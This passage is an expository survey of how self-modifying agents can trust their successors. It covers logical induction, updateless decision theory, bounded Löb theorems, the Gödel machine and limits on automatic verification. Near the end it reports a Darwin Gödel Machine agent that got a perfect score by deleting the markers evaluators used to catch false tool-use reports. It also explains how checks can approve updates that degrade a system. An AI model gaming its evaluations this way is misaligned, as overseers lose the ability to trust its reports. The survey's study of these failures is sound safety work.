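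An inductor's current probability for a sentence also comes to match the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence on a chosen later day. This match is not enough for trust, because it can hold even when someone expects their later beliefs to be wrong. Someone who gives a claim 50% might expect to learn the answer tomorrow but then believe the opposite, and their expected probability for tomorrow would still be 50%.

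The self-trust theorem excludes such cases. Roughly, given that the later probability of φ is above p, the current probability of φ is at least p, with an error that shrinks to zero. This replaces "if I prove φ, then φ" with "if I come to consider φ likely, then φ is likely". The boundary at p has to be gradual because a sharp one would fail for liar sentences such as χ, which is certainly false if its later probability is 0.8 or more.

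All these guarantees are asymptotic. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so each trader may still win a finite amount from the market's mistakes. Changing an inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days leaves it an inductor, so on any given day it might be certain of something false. The self-trust theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the particular day on which an agent decides whether to replace itself. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. The algorithm also only assigns probabilities and doesn't make decisions.

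### Updateless agents and self-modification

In a March 2025 paper, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport added decision-making. They asked when an agent that chooses actions with the highest expected utility would want to modify itself. They say a design tiles if the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the others.

Their agents use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent's policy specifies an action for every observation it might make. Under UDT, the agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. For example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, but the policy of paying gains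 $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, still using the agent's initial probabilities, while Dai's later UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once.

One assumption is enough to show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. This assumption, *Policy Fairness*, states that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour, not on how the agent arrives at its actions. For any policy π that includes self-modifications, there is a policy π′ that contains the resulting actions from the start. The two have the same effective behaviour and therefore the same expected utility.

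This proof involves almost no trust, because a single calculation fixes everything the agent will do. A realistic agent has to work out later decisions when it gets to them, which is also an assumption of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in, but in the second it doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.0 may choose red if its initial probabilities make red its likely choice in the other round.

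A first theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*, which says that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own action. Fairness supplies a policy without self-modification that is just as good as the agent's own, so coordination implies that each of that policy's actions is at least as good as the agent's. Demski and colleagues objected that the agent trusts itself through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

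### Five assumptions in place of one

Their main theorem replaces this assumption with more specific ones. An agent at observation o considers a self-modifying action m, which would force a certain response at another observation o′. The theorem assumes:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Such an action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
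- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking m is worth the same as taking an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, given that the policy already contains the response m would force.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of responses to o and o′. The agent expects at least as much from being told "the response at o′ comes from the best pair" as it does from the best pair it can name.
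- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response at o′ that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this produces.

The proof compares m with the alternatives:

1. By fairness, m is worth the same as a particular pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
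2. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action at o, given only that the response at o′ comes from the best pair.
3. By Action Coordination, this response is the one that UDT 1.0 would choose at o′.
4. The agent is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′, so this condition adds nothing.
5. So m is worth no more than the best action at o that does not modify the agent.

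The agent reasons about its later decision through the rule that produces it, as the Vingean principle requires. But the second step works only if the agent can estimate how good an unknown choice is as well as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle. The assumptions also involve expectations about expectations. Christiano's system could give these a meaning, but no program can compute that system.

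Logical induction is computable, but it is hard to combine with UDT. An inductor's early probabilities are nearly arbitrary, so commitments based on them could be terrible. On any given day, the inductor has also assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is longer than any sentence in that set. UDT would need probabilities for such lists to compare the agent's possible future states of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that supplies them, but Demski and colleagues present the rest of the adaptation to UDT only as conjecture.

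### Approximate faith in future choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess-like assumption by letting the agent's estimate of its unknown choice fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the other steps preserve the difference exactly, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. Errors in Action Coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure add to the total, so small errors at each step don't grow into a large one.

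The errors shrink if the agent learns. The paper uses a model by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) in which an agent repeatedly tests hypotheses about how much reward its options bring. Under suitable conditions, the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. But this average can tend to zero even if the agent strongly prefers self-modification on infinitely many rounds, provided those rounds become increasingly rare. This matters if the agent cannot undo a change, because one bad round is enough for it to make the change permanently.

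Some of the conditions are also demanding. The agent's estimates must track the rewards it receives, and self-modifications must still be fair and limited. One version of the theorem requires that the agent's choice at one observation carry no information about its choice at the other. It also assumes that the truly best action is not a self-modification, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

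Another version drops both conditions but requires the agent to try every pair of responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent can test the outwardly identical actions instead of modifying itself. But because it must try everything, it will sometimes do things it has good reason to think are harmful, and an agent that acts only once cannot learn this way.

### What remains of the hierarchy

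If agents trust by probability, their successors don't have to use progressively weaker logical systems. A logical inductor trusts later versions of the same algorithm, and an updateless agent can leave its design unchanged without accepting weaker mathematics.

The separation between object theory and metatheory is harder to remove. When Christiano and colleagues released their draft, a commenter on *Reflection in probabilistic logic* objected that it might "sneakily introduce a meta-language". The paper proves that a suitable P exists but does not show that the original language can define it. The objection is reasonable, since P must assign probability 0 to the combination of its own coherence and the principle that makes it trustworthy.

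The follow-up to Demski's theorem argues that no tower of beliefs about beliefs arises for learning agents. Every quantity in its bound is one of the agent's own probabilities or estimates, and the agent acts on the estimates without first judging whether they are reliable. This avoids an infinite regress in the agent's reasoning, but the agent could still be acting on bad estimates. The reason to expect good ones is a convergence theorem that the designers prove from assumptions about the agent and its environment.

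## Whether an agent needs a proof of its own soundness

Apart from designs that tile by maximising expected utility, most of the repairs so far try to give an agent a general assurance that everything its successor proves is true. Critics of this research doubt that an agent needs this assurance. An agent chooses which successor to build, so it can choose one that it knows how to verify.

Suppose an agent is considering replacing one of its sorting methods with a faster one. It needs a proof that both methods always return the same list. This is an ordinary theorem about two short programs, and its proof doesn't need to assume that any theory is sound. Changes to how the agent chooses its actions are harder to verify, but standard techniques exist for these too. One technique is to divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another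 whenever the new version might move the world from the first to the second. If no path of arrows leads to a bad group, the new version is safe. The check may reject some safe versions, because a few arrows may stand for moves that never happen, but the agent can then propose a version that is easier to verify.

This works if the agent can predict in some detail what the new version will do. It helps much less with later generations, whose designs the agent cannot foresee. For those, the agent needs the general argument, which Löb's theorem blocks.

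Designers can avoid the argument by making the agent's checker for safety proofs unmodifiable, as in the simpler of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system designs. The checker could be a verified kernel, and only the designers have to justify trusting it. The rest of the agent can still change, including how it searches for proofs.

An agent with a fixed top-level proof checker cannot improve that checker, and the design covers only changes inside the machine. If the agent wants to build a separate robot, it has to prove that the robot is safe. The obvious proof would rely on the robot containing a copy of the same checker, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. A fixed top level therefore suits an agent that modifies itself in place better than one that builds other agents.

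### Proofs of limited length

Every real agent gives up its search for a proof at some point, so its parent only needs to trust proofs up to a certain length. Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". For any particular n, a finite search settles this sentence, so T can prove it if T is consistent. But the number of texts to search grows exponentially with n. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) summarises his result that, for a large class of natural theories T, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T has a length bounded by a polynomial in n.

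A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so one of T's partial truth predicates covers them all. T can then prove, without listing the proofs, that every line of such a proof is true, and therefore that no line is 0 = 1. CT proves the truth of every line in much the same way for all proofs in PA.

Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that any proof of Con(T, n) in T needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from this lower bound. Suppose T proved "for every n, Con(T, n)". Then T could prove Con(T, n) for a particular n by substituting the number into the general statement. This would take only about log n symbols, because n has about log n digits. For large n this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound.

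The truth-predicate method works for any sentence A, not just contradictions. T can prove the statement "if A has a proof with at most n symbols, then A", and the length of T's proof of this statement is polynomial in n and the length of A. An agent with a finite list of actions can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory and ignores proofs longer than n symbols, without either agent having to give up any axioms.

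The agents may have to give up proof length instead. If approving a successor with limit n takes more than n symbols, the parent's limit must be higher than its successor's. If approval took n² symbols, a parent limited to a trillion symbols could approve a successor limited to a million, which could approve one limited to a thousand, and the line would soon end. Whether approval has to take more than n symbols is unknown, because the lower bound n^ε may be far below n. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this the *bounded consistency problem*, the question of whether Con(T, n) has a proof with about n symbols.

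Trusting a successor with a stronger theory may require far longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T), the next step up the hierarchy. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) shows that if all theories of a certain class had such proofs for the next step, they would also have them for every finite number of steps.

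Some extensions of a theory can be trusted on the basis of short proofs. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, considers theories S with finitely many axioms that can code finite sequences of their objects. If elementary reasoning shows that S + φ is consistent whenever S is, then S has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S + φ. For example, the class theory GB has such proofs for GB with the axiom of choice. Con(S) does not meet this condition, because S + Con(S) would then prove its own consistency. So if Pudlák is right, the hierarchy remains under the restriction to short proofs, but as a difference in proof length.

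### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The short proofs above each cover one limit. Critch (2016) shows what happens if a theory can establish the same kind of trust for all limits at once. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof in T with at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be any formula about the number k.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose T proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all sufficiently large k. Then for all sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof in T with at most k symbols.

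The proof follows Löb's, but also counts symbols. Choose a function g(k) that grows much more slowly than k, but faster than log k.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula S(k) that T proves equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols, then φ(k)".
2. Suppose, reasoning in T, that S(k) does have such a proof. T can check the proof internally, which takes more symbols than the proof itself. Combining the proof with the check gives a proof of φ(k). Because g grows slowly, this fits within k symbols when k is large.
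3. By the assumption of the theorem, φ(k) is then true. So T has proved S(k) for all large k.
4. This general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for large k the total is less than g(k).
5. T can verify step 4 too. So S(k) has a proof of the required length, and φ(k) follows for all large k. Applying this conclusion to a particular k again takes few symbols.

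An agent cannot avoid the Löbian obstacle by leaving the successor's limit unspecified. If it could prove, for all large k, that a successor with limit k will be right about whether an action is safe, it would already have a short proof that the action is safe.

The theorem can also be used to prove that programs will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. The program FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Let φ(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, and T can prove this implication for every k. The bounded Löb theorem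 then implies that the two copies cooperate when k is large enough.

If T is sound, FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The designers have to know that T is sound to rely on this, but FairBotₖ doesn't need a proof of T's soundness. It acts on the proofs it finds, and Löb's theorem helps it find one.

In step 2, Critch assumed that checking a proof inside T takes a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for one concrete system, PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". They proved that the number of symbols is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This bound is enough for the argument because g(k) can be roughly the seventeenth root of k, which still grows faster than log k. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the theory's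 approximately 159,000 lines, and the Lean kernel has checked all of them.

Their work also shows that a proof-based agent may be unable to prove a true statement about its own action within its search limit. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. A sound theory has no such proof of k symbols or fewer, because the program would find it and cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. The program therefore defects. In general, proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search allowed.

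This matters when one agent's choice depends on another agent's proof search failing. PrudentBot, an earlier program with no length limit on proofs, handled such cases by searching higher in the hierarchy, in PA + Con(PA). Agents with length limits can only try a higher limit. For several pairs of programs, the outcome depends on the answer to the bounded consistency problem, and Duclaux and colleagues report the outcome under each possible answer.

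Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the open problem of how many symbols the shortest proof of P may need, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, verifying in T the proof of the self-referential sentence adds the most length. If this verification has polynomial length, so does the whole argument. Levine wants explicit constants for a standard system, which would show how large k must be for two copies of FairBotₖ to cooperate. Existing proofs show that some threshold exists but do not calculate it.

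### From the Gödel machine to tests

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that making it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. This requirement prevents the machine from adopting a small improvement when it can expect to find a better one soon.

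The Löbian obstacle also applies to this design whenever a rewrite's value depends on later rewrites that the new version will make because of its own proofs. The machine can still approve changes, such as a faster sorting method, if it can establish their benefits without relying on later proofs.

Requiring proof also makes the machine very cautious. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any machine of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than the current one, the machine has to prove that the current one never outputs 1. This is a Pi-1 sentence, and no sound theory with mechanically recognisable axioms proves every true Pi-1 sentence. A stronger theory would let the machine accept more improvements, but never all of them.

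In practice, nobody can prove the benefit of most changes to a large program. Jenny Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proofs with tests in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* of 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents that use a language model. At each step it picks an agent, which edits its own code to produce a new agent. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Less successful agents can also stay, because their descendants may do better.

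Over 80 steps, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents found better ways to edit files and to compare several attempts at a solution. The language model did not change, and the agents could not modify the process that selected and tested them, so this system also had a fixed top level.

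These gains show that an agent can usefully improve itself without proving anything about itself, but they don't show that tests are enough for safety. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluators used to detect false reports.

Small error rates also add up. An agent that makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, should expect about a thousand failures. A mistaken self-modification can affect every later decision, whereas a wrong prediction about the world may spoil only one action. This is the main reason to want proofs for at least the changes that could alter an agent's goals.

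### What an automatic check can guarantee

Moser and colleagues studied the limits of any automatic check on updates, whether it uses tests, proofs or another AI. Their first theorem states that no program that always halts can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. The score is again 1 for a program that outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the current agent scores 0 and consider an update that works as follows:

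1. It runs the check on itself.
2. If the check accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the check rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the check accepts this update, the update is no better than the current agent, but if the check rejects it, the update is an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this self-reference, as it did in Turing's completeness proof.

The check also fails if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Making the check random does not help, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of coin tosses and work out the most likely verdict. Keeping the check secret makes a bad update harder to construct, but such an update still exists. The theorems do not apply to a check that consults a human.

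As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the first theorem is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. An agent that cares about safety can also tolerate this result, because it doesn't have to accept every improvement. If the proof system is sound, a check that accepts an update only with a valid proof never makes things worse.

An automatic check can do everything required if time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose an answer counts only if it arrives within a fixed number of steps. The check can then run every proposal for that many steps and pick one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one. The self-referential update no longer causes trouble, because it has to run the check before answering. The check takes longer than the time limit, so the update scores 0.

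But the limited score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count toward the limited score. Its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. After the first update, the agent solves one task quickly but fails at another, so its limited score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five such updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails at the other five. The check approves every update because the limited score rises each time, even though the true score drops from 10 to 5.

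This requires no self-reference and no attempt to deceive. It is arguably no loss to a user who needs the answers within the time limit, but it is a serious loss to one who chose the limit only so that testing would use fewer resources. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much higher limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the updates adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

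### Whether incompleteness makes general AI unverifiable

Several papers from 2026 use theorems of this kind to argue that people can never verify the safety of sufficiently general AI. Most of these theorems are correct, but they show only that no single verifier settles every case, not that nobody can verify a useful system.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of a case, such as a record of a car's sensor readings and actions, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proves that for large n, a sound theory never proves a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". If it did, a short program could search for such a proof and output x, so the complexity of x would not exceed n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases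 above a certain complexity.

This conclusion does not follow, because a theory can prove that x complies without proving that x is complex. Suppose the policy is that the car's speed never exceeds 50. PA can prove that a compliant record of speeds complies, however long and irregular it is, by checking each number in turn. If no machine can check a policy, a given theory cannot certify some of the compliant cases, but this is because of the policy, not the complexity of the cases. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, which is sensible, but a program that checks these proofs is also a fixed verifier.

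Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, concludes more modestly that every system reasoning in a sufficiently strong theory leaves some logical tasks unsolved. This is correct, but it is a limit on capability, and a stronger theory can solve the particular tasks that a weaker one leaves unsolved.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most ambitious of these arguments. It starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. But developers do not need such an algorithm. They can write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and discard any design for which they find no proof.

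Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue against avoiding Rice's theorem by considering only finite machines. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M from start to halt, and this sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if M halts. A program that listed exactly the sentences true in all finite structures could therefore be used to list every program that never halts, which is impossible.

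But this again concerns all sentences together. People often prove particular statements about every finite size, for instance that a sorting method works for lists of any length. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that one can in principle verify a single finite system at one moment, although the calculation may take too long to be practical.

A system that modifies itself can have a lasting safety guarantee even if its behaviour keeps changing. Suppose a program can rewrite itself in any way, but a fixed filter replaces each command to open a certain valve with "do nothing". A proof of a few lines shows that the whole system never opens the valve, whatever the program inside becomes. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita infers this from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every system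 and every method of self-modification, whether a safety property will survive the next change.

Gumbau Mezquita considers such measures a sacrifice of generality. In this example, the system loses only the action that the safety requirement already forbids. With more complicated requirements, a filter would have to block many harmless actions too. And no one has defined a requirement such as "do not harm anyone" precisely enough to build a filter for it. That is a serious difficulty for verifying general AI, but incompleteness does not cause it.

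Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The supervised AI can find a proof that its next version is safe, and a small program such as HOL Light's kernel can check it.

Another theorem in the paper, which matters more in practice, concerns checks that examine a limited amount of evidence and never reject evidence of correct behaviour. For any such check, some sequence of self-modifications passes at every stage even though the system is unsafe throughout. This happens because the unsafe behaviour can always lie outside what the check examines, as the slow answers did in the example from Moser and colleagues. A test suite like the one used for the Darwin Gödel Machine has this weakness,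 which a proof covering all inputs avoids.
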